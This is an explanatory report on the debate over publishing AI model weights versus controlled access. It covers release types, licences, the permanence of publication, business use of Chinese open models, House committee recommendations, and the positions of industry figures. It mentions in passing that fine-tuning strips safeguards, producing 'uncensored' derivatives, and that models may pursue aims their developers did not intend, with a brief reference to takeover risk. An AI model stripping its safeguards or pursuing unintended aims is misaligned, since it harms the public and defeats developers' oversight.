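# Open and closed release of AI models: risks, benefits and monitoring in science and society

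## What open and closed release mean

Open and closed release are the two broad ways developers make AI models available. In an open release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds, and anyone may download them. In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights on machines it controls and lets people use the model only through a service, such as a chat website. The choice matters to scientists who want to look inside a model, to companies that want to build on one without depending on a supplier, and to anyone worried about what a criminal or a hostile state could do with an unsupervised copy. It also affects the developer's income, because publishing the weights allows others to sell access to the same model.

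The question has become more pressing as the gap in ability between open and closed models has shrunk. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average.

### What weights are

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. The software turns a user's request into numbers, combines them with the weights in a fixed series of calculations, and turns the result back into text. Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly on huge amounts of data. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed.

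A finished AI model is a set of ordinary computer files. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, consists of 2.8 trillion numbers. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which fits on one consumer hard drive.

Anyone who has the model's files can run it on their own machines, with no connection to the developer, and inspect its internal calculations. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose. Bengio and colleagues mention adapting models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, which are measures meant to stop harmful use. People often publish their modified versions, which are called derivative models.

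Users of a hosted service can put questions to the model, build it into their own software if the developer offers a programming interface, and sometimes pay to have it fine-tuned on the developer's machines. They cannot see the weights, switch off the filters around the model, or use it without sending their data to somebody else's computer. They also cannot keep using a version of the model after the developer changes or retires it.

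### The range of release types

Between a model that never leaves the laboratory and one that comes with everything needed to rebuild it lie several intermediate arrangements.

| Release type | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Google's Flamingo |
| Chat service or app | Answers, through the developer's own interface | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Answers, inside the user's own software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
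| Hosted fine-tuning | A customised version that stays on the developer's machines | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Vetted download | The weights, for approved applicants | Meta's first Llama, 2023 |
| Public weights | The weights, for anyone | DeepSeek-R1, Meta's Llama 4 |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, training code and documentation | Ai2's Olmo |

The idea of a range goes back to Solaiman (2023). *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* distinguished six levels of access, one of which was gradual or staged access. It may be clearer to think of staged release as movement along the range, in which the developer widens access in steps and tests the model between them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that each step gives developers and defenders a chance to watch how people adopt the model before access widens again.

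A model can also fall into several rows of the table at once. Moonshot, for example, publishes the weights of Kimi K3 and also sells hosted access to it. Developers can also vet users without letting them download the model. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, the organisations it approved could use the model but did not receive the files.

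*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy, which fairly describes the options, since there are several in between. But the steps between them are not equally large. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws a hard line at the point where the weights become public, because the developer can still intervene until then. Vetted download is close to that line. The licence may forbid approved users to share the files, but they have complete copies, and a single leaked copy is enough to make the model public.

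### Why "open source" is often the wrong name

Newspapers and developers routinely call published models "open source". In software, the term means that people may use, study, modify and share a program without asking the owner's permission. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, applies the same four freedoms to AI. In the organisation's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James divides a model into weights, code and training data. She reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers publish the weights, the training code, and either the data or a detailed account of how they built it. The organisation exists to promote open source and so has a stake in guarding the term, but the distinction does affect research. With only the weights, a researcher can see what a model does but not what it learned from. Olmo's published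 data allowed researchers to insert new facts into the training material and then track when the model memorised or forgot them.

Most published models fail this test on the data and code, and some also fail on the licence. Bengio and colleagues do not count Meta's Llama models as open source because their licence has restrictive conditions and they come without training code.

Kimi K3 shows how the label drifts. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports the company's claim to a first for open source, while Moonshot's own description of the model on its download page uses "open-weight". The second term is the accurate one. The licence that Moonshot AI wrote for K3 gives broad rights to copy, modify and sell, with two exceptions:

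- A business that sells access to language models, and whose group has revenue above $20 million in any twelve months, needs a separate agreement before it can use K3 commercially.
- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. Willison notes that an earlier model, K2, came out in July 2025 with only the naming rule. The clause about hosting businesses is therefore new, and it protects Moonshot's own sales of hosted access. According to SemiAnalysis, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, another Chinese developer, carries the MIT licence, a standard software licence with hardly any conditions. But a generous licence covers only what the developer has published, so it doesn't give outsiders the data that the company has kept private.

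### Who holds which lever

Much of the argument about release is about control after launch. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the abilities a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights, which are detecting and disrupting misuse, improving safeguards as weaknesses are found, controlling who has access, and withdrawing the model. It also lists what users gain, including private hosting and a model that no supplier can alter. The table compares the two lists.

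| Lever | Closed model | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | The developer can record requests and answers | Whoever runs the copy; the developer sees only traffic on its own service |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer, for all users | Whoever runs the copy, who may leave them out |
| Account bans | The developer | Each hosting company, for its own customers; nobody, for a private copy |
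| Patches | The developer, for everyone at once | The developer can publish a fix; each user decides whether to install it |
| Withdrawal | The developer | Nobody; websites can delete only the copies they host |
| Control of versions | The developer, who can change or retire a version that users rely on | Each user, who can keep one version indefinitely |
| Local privacy | None; requests go to machines the developer controls | The user, if the model runs on the user's own machines |
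| Freedom to modify | The developer; users get hosted fine-tuning at most | Each user, subject to the licence |

Once a model's weights are public, the developer's interventions no longer apply to private copies. But many users never download the model, and each company that hosts it can log requests, apply filters and close accounts. Zhang's claim that none of the developer's interventions exist after release is therefore too strong for users as a whole. GLM-5.2, for instance, is available through Z.ai's own service, through the cloud company Cloudflare and in more than 20 third-party coding tools, according to Dataconomy. However, no single party can restrict every user, and a user whom one host turns away can go to another or run the model on a private machine.

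Several rows describe the same fact as both a benefit and a risk. Running a model on its own computers lets a hospital keep patient records away from any supplier, but it also lets a fraudster hide his requests from anyone who might report them. A scientist can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same published model, whereas a closed developer may have retired its model by then. But when somebody finds a flaw in a published model, the old version stays in circulation, and Bengio and colleagues point out that products built on it inherit the flaw.

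### Why publication is permanent

A developer that publishes weights cannot take them back, because other people then have the files. It can delete its own download page and ask the websites that host models to remove copies. Bengio and colleagues regard these removals as a significant barrier to casual misusers, who may not know where else to look. A determined person can still use any surviving copy, whether on another site or on somebody's disk.

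Copies of openly released models spread quickly. Hugging Face, where Moonshot published Kimi K3, also hosts a private user's complete duplicate of the release, with 118 files, last updated on July 27, 2026, the day the official weights came out. The page for *GLM-5.3*, which Z.ai published in August, shows 410,074 downloads in one month, along with three fine-tuned derivatives and 37 compressed ones. One organisation may download the same files many times, so the figure is not a count of users, but a developer could not recall copies on that scale.

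A developer that keeps a model closed can publish it later, after more testing or once defences have improved, but it cannot undo publication. A developer that is unsure therefore gains something by waiting. In the meantime, however, researchers and smaller companies go without the model, and another developer may publish an equally good one first, in which case the delay achieves little. Permanence makes a mistaken release more serious, but whether a release is a mistake depends largely on its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do.

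The weights of a closed model can also become public against the developer's will, through theft or a careless insider, and this is as permanent as an open release. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. However, people with legitimate access have leaked weights, as happened with Meta's Llama in 2023.

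### Who can run a published model

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but running it is harder because the whole model has to sit in the fast memory of specialised chips. K3 has a design called a mixture of experts. Its layers contain 896 separate blocks of weights, and each fragment of text passes through only 16 of them. The model therefore uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights at any moment, which reduces the amount of computation. But the next fragment may need different blocks, so all of them must stay in memory.

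vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide by the makers of a widely used program for running models, recommends eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X. The model "can barely fit" in a single B300 server, and with NVIDIA's B200 chips the minimum is 16. Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more chips for efficient service, according to the cloud company Hyperstack.

That rules out buying the machines for nearly every household and many university departments, but they can also be rented. In a test on July 28, 2026, Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 older NVIDIA H100 chips for $64 an hour. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the files alone would fill 20 of them. Hyperstack sells this kind of rental and reported a single run, so the figure is more a vendor's demonstration than a typical price. At that rate, a month of continuous use would cost roughly $46,000, and an afternoon a few hundred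 dollars. That deters a hobbyist from leaving the model on, but it would not stop a company or an organised criminal group.

Smaller models need far less hardware. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch cautions that the real delay may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to the benchmark tests. Compressed versions of larger models also need less hardware than the originals, usually with some loss of quality.

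*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of release timing, treats the publication date as a poor measure of access, because what a small hospital or a national laboratory can run depends on memory, the number of chips, the engineering work and which smaller derivatives exist. It proposes recording four dates for each model: the announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of the weights, and when a given kind of user can use the model.

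### From GPT-2 to GLM-5.3

The gap between the first and third of those dates has varied widely, and so have the reasons for it. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 out of concern about misuse. Moonshot said in its announcement on its product website, Kimi, that it was using the time before K3's weights came out to settle technical details with hosting partners. Whatever the stated reason, a delay also leaves the developer as the only seller of its newest model for a time.

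- **2019:** OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February, published smaller versions first, and released the largest weights 264 days after the announcement.
- **2023:** Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in February, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download.
- **2024:** The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, advised in July against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended that the government monitor the risks.
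- **January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on the day it announced the model, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on a number of tests.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.
- **June 2026:** Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on June 13 and published the weights afterwards, and AISI found it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at the time of testing.
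- **July 2026:** Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on July 16 and published the weights eleven days later, making it the largest open-weight model up to then.
- **August 2026:** Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted service and scheduled the weights for two weeks later, after further safety evaluation, as TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported.

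## The case for publishing model weights by default

People who favour publication by default think developers should be free to release a model's weights unless someone can show a strong reason not to. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, governments should restrict a powerful open model only when it poses "an unacceptable risk that cannot be mitigated through less costly means". This is a hard position to hold because publication is permanent, and evidence of harm may arrive only after the weights have spread. Many of its defenders accept that the dangers are real. The chip maker Nvidia, quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), concedes that people can misuse open models for cyberattacks but insists that such risks "are not unique to open systems".

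### The open letter of July 2026

The industry's main statement of the case is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24. At the time, officials in Washington were threatening sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and Moonshot was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3. Nvidia's copy lists the 25 original signers, including Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By August 3, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Anthropic had not signed. The Open Source Initiative and Ai2, the non-profit institute that builds the Olmo models, had not signed either, although both favour openness. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent American limits on open-weight models.

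The signers begin with the open-source software movement of the 1980s, whose products now support most of the internet. They expect open-weight models to play a similar role, because startups, universities and public bodies could build on advanced AI without training it themselves. They admit that published weights "carry real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can also "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that a country relying on a few of them risks everything failing at once.

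Their requests are fairly modest. They want the US government to widen access to computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also ask policymakers to distinguish ordinary distillation (training one model on another's outputs) from unlawful copying. They do not claim that every developer should publish. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that the world "needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models", as Fortune (2026) reported. The signers never mention China, as Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out, despite a debate in Washington about Chinese models.

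### What supporters expect from published weights

Price matters most to many businesses. If the licence allows it, any company may sell access to a published model, so hosts compete to offer the same model cheaply. A user with suitable machines can run the model without a host and, as the Open Source Initiative notes, pay only for electricity and hardware, though these are still expensive for the largest models. The saving is clearest in routine work, such as summarising support calls, where a smaller model is good enough. The letter's signers want organisations to keep the most expensive models for the hardest problems and use cheap, specialised ones for other work.

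Publishing weights also gives customers more bargaining power, because a company that holds the weights does not have to accept a supplier's later changes to the price, the terms or the model. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, lists price, private hosting and proven usefulness for security work among the reasons American firms turn to Chinese models.

The freedom to adapt a model is especially valuable for languages and specialist fields that large developers neglect. A company has little commercial reason to improve its model's command of a language with few paying users, but a university in the region where it is spoken can fine-tune a published model on local texts without anyone's approval. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning, but they choose which models to offer and can end the service. The university still needs enough text and computing power.

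The argument closest to the open-source tradition is that openness allows outside scrutiny. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng maintains that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer". The July letter's signers likewise promise that a broad community will find and fix the flaws in open-weight models. But Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) sets a higher standard than the letter does, arguing that researchers who want to check a developer's claims need the training data, the code and intermediate versions of the model as well as the final weights. Anyone can read an open-source program's code line by line, whereas most published models come without their training data. Weights alone allow a good deal of testing, but the comparison with software is weaker than the signers suggest.

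The signers also argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and publication makes such models available to small hospitals as well as banks. After a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models, analysed the attack with an open-weight model after a hosted one refused. Lambert warned in April in *Interconnects*, his AI newsletter and podcast, that restricting open models could weaken cybersecurity. But publication also gives attackers these models, so the argument depends on whether defenders or attackers gain more.

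Some supporters would move the legal duties away from models. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants governments to regulate applications, so that employment law, in an example The Next Web reported, would bind an AI hiring tool whatever kind of model it contains. Ng makes a similar point by comparing a model to a hammer, whose effects depend mostly on the person holding it. Regulating applications works well for a hiring tool, because a regulator can fine the known company that operates it, but less well for an anonymous attacker who is already breaking the law.

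The most far-reaching argument for publishing weights is that it limits the concentration of power. If a handful of companies own all the capable models, they decide who may use them, at what price and for what research. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons, but still objects to letting a few firms control access to the most advanced work and choose which research may go ahead. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation, considers the clearest argument for open models to be that they prevent a mass concentration of power and treat the technology as a public good. Her 2023 paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, counted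 decentralised control among the benefits of openness but argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release.

The case for publishing weights doesn't depend on open models matching the best closed ones. Nathan Lambert told Turing Post that he doesn't expect open models to ever catch up. He values them because they let outsiders explore ideas that companies would not pursue, and he calls them "the engine for the next ten years of AI research".

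### How widely businesses use open-weight models

The most detailed evidence on business use comes from critics of Chinese AI. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in November 2026. The two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, opened their inquiry in April and obtained documents and briefings from three American companies. The table draws on two accounts of their findings, IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

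| Company | Chinese technology | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen | An assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts; summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| Anysphere | A base model from Moonshot | The foundation of Composer 2, the main in-house model in its Cursor coding tool |
| DoorDash | 25 model families | Various uses, each family costing at least $5,000 in computing and operation |

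The chairmen presented these companies as illustrations, so the table cannot show how common such use is. DoorDash's threshold is also low, since 25 families at $5,000 each would come to only $125,000. The Airbnb figures are more informative because they describe a large operation that runs every day on models the company downloaded.

Broader but imperfect counts point the same way. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over a year on the leading public repository, according to the House report. Downloads are a poor measure of use because an engineer may download a model, try it once and delete it. OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers access many models, measures how much text each model processes. The three most popular models by that measure in October were Chinese, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter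 China models*. But OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to whatever is cheapest, and its figures exclude everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly.

Spending figures leave out much of this activity. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. Even buyers of a finished product may not know which model it uses. The origin of Composer 2 became public only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

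The value of all this use is harder to determine. The Open Source Initiative cites an estimate that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion to its users, but that figure covers conventional software. The value of Qwen to Airbnb is the difference between what the company spends on running it and what it would pay for the next-best model that does the same job. Counts of downloads and conversations don't measure that difference, but they do show that large companies with other options chose open-weight models, which is reasonable evidence that those companies value the savings or the added control.

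### The House chairmen's recommendations and the case against them

Garbarino and Moolenaar fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of network equipment. American carriers went on buying the cheap equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The main items among the chairmen's 12 recommendations stop short of a general ban on Chinese models:

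- Build an American open-weight alternative. The chairmen separately urged President Trump to open federal computing resources to companies that develop such models and to direct agencies to use them.
- Bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.
- Set a standard for recording where a model comes from, and create an "AI bill of materials" that tells buyers which models a product contains.
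- Test Chinese models systematically.

The chairmen agree with the industry letter that American open-weight models are needed. The letter's signers also asked for help with computing power. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Just Security reported that others in Washington had discussed tougher steps, including a national emergency declaration that would restrict commercial dealings in Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes a slower approach that relies on purchasing rules and public pressure.

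Supporters of the House report doubt that companies will weigh the risk themselves. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, as saying that firms "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". The chairmen also cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects, a flaw that would remain even if the models ran on American servers.

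Opponents of restrictions focus on cost. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares the restrictions with the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the United States, which left Americans with higher prices and less choice while Chinese makers gained ground elsewhere. Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* predicts that startups would bear more of the cost than the large AI companies, and that American researchers would know less about models that everyone else could still use. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, reports the related worry that protection would mainly benefit expensive closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper with an obvious interest of its own, also makes the cost argument in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI*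 (2026).

These objections are much stronger against a general ban than against the chairmen's plan. Most businesses could still use Chinese models if they were barred from federal work, and American researchers would learn more about the models through systematic testing. The restriction would be a real burden on federal contractors, especially while American alternatives are weaker. The bill of materials seems easiest to defend, because buyers could use it to find out what Cursor's customers learned by accident.

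The comparison with Huawei is also weaker than the chairmen suggest. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses. The committees themselves accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. A downloaded model keeps working if its developer changes the terms for later versions, though a company that needs every new version is more exposed. Kimi K3's licence already requires large hosting businesses to negotiate separately, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

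### Whether publication spreads power

Some of the strongest criticism of the power argument comes from people who also distrust the large closed developers. In a piece for the AI Now Institute (2026), Meredith Whittaker accuses promoters of open AI of "narrative arbitrage", or using the good reputation of open-source software to promote a technology that does not fully share its virtues. A volunteer with a laptop can rewrite a program, but few organisations can afford to train a leading AI model, and the largest models are expensive even to run.

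Whittaker developed the point with Widder and West in *Why open AI systems are actually closed and why this matters*, which examined the data, labour, software and computing power behind AI as well as the models. They found that the most open systems allow some oversight and experimentation, but that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2025) warn in *Unbundling AI Openness* that large firms can even use openness to strengthen their position. For example, a company that earns its money from cloud computing can give away a model to undercut rivals that depend on selling theirs.

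The supply of strong open models is also concentrated. Lambert (2026) observed in February, in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, that all the open models attracting attention over the previous year had come from China, whereas earlier ones were nearly always Meta's. In the ranking that the House committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. A business that switches from OpenAI to Qwen gains control over the copy it runs but still depends on a large company for the next model.

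These companies may also stop publishing. According to Uren, Zixuan Li of Z.ai said in November 2025 that openness was necessary "right now for people to use our models", which suggests that the policy could change once the company has enough users. 4o4-ai's *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* summarises an essay in which Lambert argues that the number of organisations releasing near-frontier open models is shrinking. Training costs are rising and developers feel pressure to sell what they build, so he thinks only a jointly funded consortium can sustain open development.

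Publishing weights reduces market power over existing models, as supporters argue. The developer cannot control private copies, and dozens of companies may host the same model, so none of them has as much power over customers as the sole seller of a closed model. But publication does not give anyone else the means to train the next model.

New releases have given users more suppliers to choose from. The Reuters story on the House report lists three American models: Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Inkling, from the startup Thinking Machines. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter model Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo, which it presents as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's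 Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. These releases make users less dependent on China, but most of the new suppliers are very large or well-funded companies.

American open models trail even though the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity, according to an estimate cited by Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. The harder problem is earning money from models that people can download for free, and some open-weight developers report trouble raising capital. Hedlin proposes that the government promise to pay tens of billions of dollars for American open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and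 safety. He also proposes that agencies prefer such models where they need to customise and host their own, and that closed developers sell the right to train on their outputs. If the power argument depends on a steady supply of new open models, somebody has to pay for them, and public money would tie that supply to the government's priorities.

### Who gains from the argument

The signers of the July letter have clear commercial reasons to want more open models. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train and run them. Artzi notes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia benefits from having many such customers, none strong enough to design their own chips. Hugging Face distributes open models and has passed $100 million in yearly revenue, according to Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) in *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI*, an interview published by Andreessen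 Horowitz, another signer. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers that customers use to run open models, and DoorDash saves money by using open models. OpenAI and Google fit this pattern less well because they mainly sell closed models. Artzi suspects that some of the later signers joined for public relations.

Opponents of open release also have interests at stake. Ng accuses closed developers of stoking fear to win rules that would hamper their competitors. Uren repeats a claim that leading laboratories or their allies lobby the Trump administration for a ban every three to five months, though the claim comes from a single unnamed source in an Axios report. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* treats the dispute as partly a fight over who captures the value of AI.

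The most credible arguments are those accepted by people who gain little from them. Ai2, which says it does not seek profit, and the Open Source Initiative both argue for outside scrutiny, although they want developers to release more than weights. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sells closed models and is the best-known sceptic of open ones, but he agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He disputes the signers' claims about safety, arguing that broad access may well help attackers more than defenders and that publication may make safeguards harder to develop.

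## The case for keeping dangerous capabilities behind controlled access

Supporters of controlled access want developers to keep the weights private for any model that could help someone cause harm on a mass scale, and to offer the model only through a service where the developer can monitor use and close accounts. Most supporters would not restrict the great majority of models. They worry about a few abilities, chiefly breaking into computer systems and making biological weapons, and about the few models capable enough to have them.

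### The argument from permanence

The argument has four premises:

1. Some AI abilities can cause mass harm.
2. Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards.
3. Publication is permanent.
4. A developer that keeps the weights can still publish them later.

The first two premises mean that publishing a model with a dangerous ability gives that ability to everyone, including people who want to misuse it. The other two mean that a developer can correct a needless delay but not a mistaken release. A developer that doesn't know whether its model is dangerous should therefore wait until it knows more.

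Delaying a model's release deprives users of its benefits, so the expected harm must also be large enough to justify the delay. Suppose there is a 1% chance that publishing a model would enable an attack that does $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so a delay that prevents the attack is worthwhile if users lose less than that in the meantime. But a delay may prevent nothing, for instance if testers learn nothing new during it.

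The permanence of open release matters more for some capabilities than for others. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, points out that later safety improvements do not reach models that are already public. He expects people in 2035 to bypass the safeguards of today's best models easily, while any biological knowledge in those models will be as deadly as it is now. Hacking ability probably becomes less dangerous sooner, because defenders can fix the flaws that an old model can find.

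A published model can also gain abilities after its release. Meta published the weights of its largest Llama 3 model in July 2024. By February 2025, developers could cheaply teach such a model to reason at length by fine-tuning it on about a thousand worked examples. A test at release would have missed what the model could do seven months later.

### Which premise each critic denies

Hardly anyone disputes that publication is permanent, but Nathan Lambert doubts that it would be so dangerous, at least for hacking. In early autumn 2026 he wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden jump in danger. He based this on GLM-5.3, which he judged to have reached the same level of hacking ability. More than a month after Z.ai published that model's weights, he saw little public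 evidence of new harm.

A rush of critical software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on October 30, 2026, Lambert still largely held his view but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. His evidence covers a short period, and attacks can take months to discover, so it weakens predictions of immediate collapse more than it weakens the premise itself.

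antirez, the programmer who created the Redis database, also thinks that open models are not yet that dangerous, although he considers them close to the limit. He objects more strongly to the remedy. Volunteers who maintain open-source software cannot find all their own bugs unless they get into a special access programme, whereas a well-funded attacker can train an open-weight model for the job.

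The second premise currently has good support. CFG, a European think tank, notes that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open-weight models, from which people have deliberately removed the safeguards. That support could weaken if developers find safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Even Dario Amodei, who doubts that open models are safe, mentions promising research on the problem.

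Scott Alexander accepts most of the case for controlled access but rejects early restrictions. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he argues that governments resist preparing for a threat but react fiercely once it has done some damage, so he expects them to restrict open models after the first serious AI-assisted crimes, well before criminals can do anything catastrophic. He argues that AI will make a bioterrorist twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective. The median death toll in the non-state bioterrorist attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. He thinks campaigning for a ban now would use up political support better saved for the risk of AI takeover, which may come with no warning.

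Alexander concedes that, because bioterrorism is rare and AI is progressing fast, there may be no small attack before a large one becomes possible. A ban after the first attack also would not recall the models already in circulation, so his plan works only if those models are too weak to help with the worst attacks.

### Amodei's position

The best-known statement of the case is Amodei's of July 27, 2026, published on Anthropic's website. It is milder than many of its critics assume. He writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them.

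His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. The danger is the same whether or not that government publishes its models, and the worst model might be one it trains in secret for its army. His second fear is that criminals and terrorists will misuse AI, and that models will pursue aims their developers did not intend. On both counts, he thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones, because nobody can reliably monitor their use or withdraw them. But he sees no point in stopping American businesses from using them, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

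Instead he proposes mandatory safety tests before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, from any country. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He wants the tests to settle whether openness adds risk and whether developers can reduce it. He is most worried about biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He says defending against such an attack would take years even in the best case, citing the American programme to develop Covid vaccines.

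Alexander calls Amodei's statement ambiguous because it does not say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails a test. This omission matters because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If the developer must withhold the weights of a model that fails, Amodei's position amounts to controlled access for the most capable models.

### Brockman's warning and the stricter view

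OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, makes a narrower case about timing. In *The Defender's Window* (August 2026), he wrote that OpenAI had begun earlier that year to release its models' hacking abilities only to trusted defenders. Since then, other companies had published open-weight models only a few months behind. He warned that the next one, due at the end of August, seemed "likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name the model, but his link led to GLM-5.3, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*.

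OpenAI reasons that controlled access gives defenders a head start. According to its *The defender’s window is closing*, defenders have two advantages over attackers. They can give AI agents direct access to their own code, and they can use better models than the open-weight ones available to everyone. The second advantage lasts only as long as open models trail closed ones, and only for defenders who have access. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI therefore argues against limiting the better models to a very small number of partners and wants to equip trusted defenders much more widely.

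Brockman does not want to restrict open models in general. According to 财联社's *OpenAI总裁布罗克曼* (2026), a Chinese wire report on his September podcast appearance, he said any slowdown in AI should mainly affect the companies building the most powerful models, with supercomputers that cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He would leave open-source models and hobby projects alone. This is hard to reconcile with his August warning once an open-weight model has dangerous abilities, because both the exemption and the warning would apply to it.

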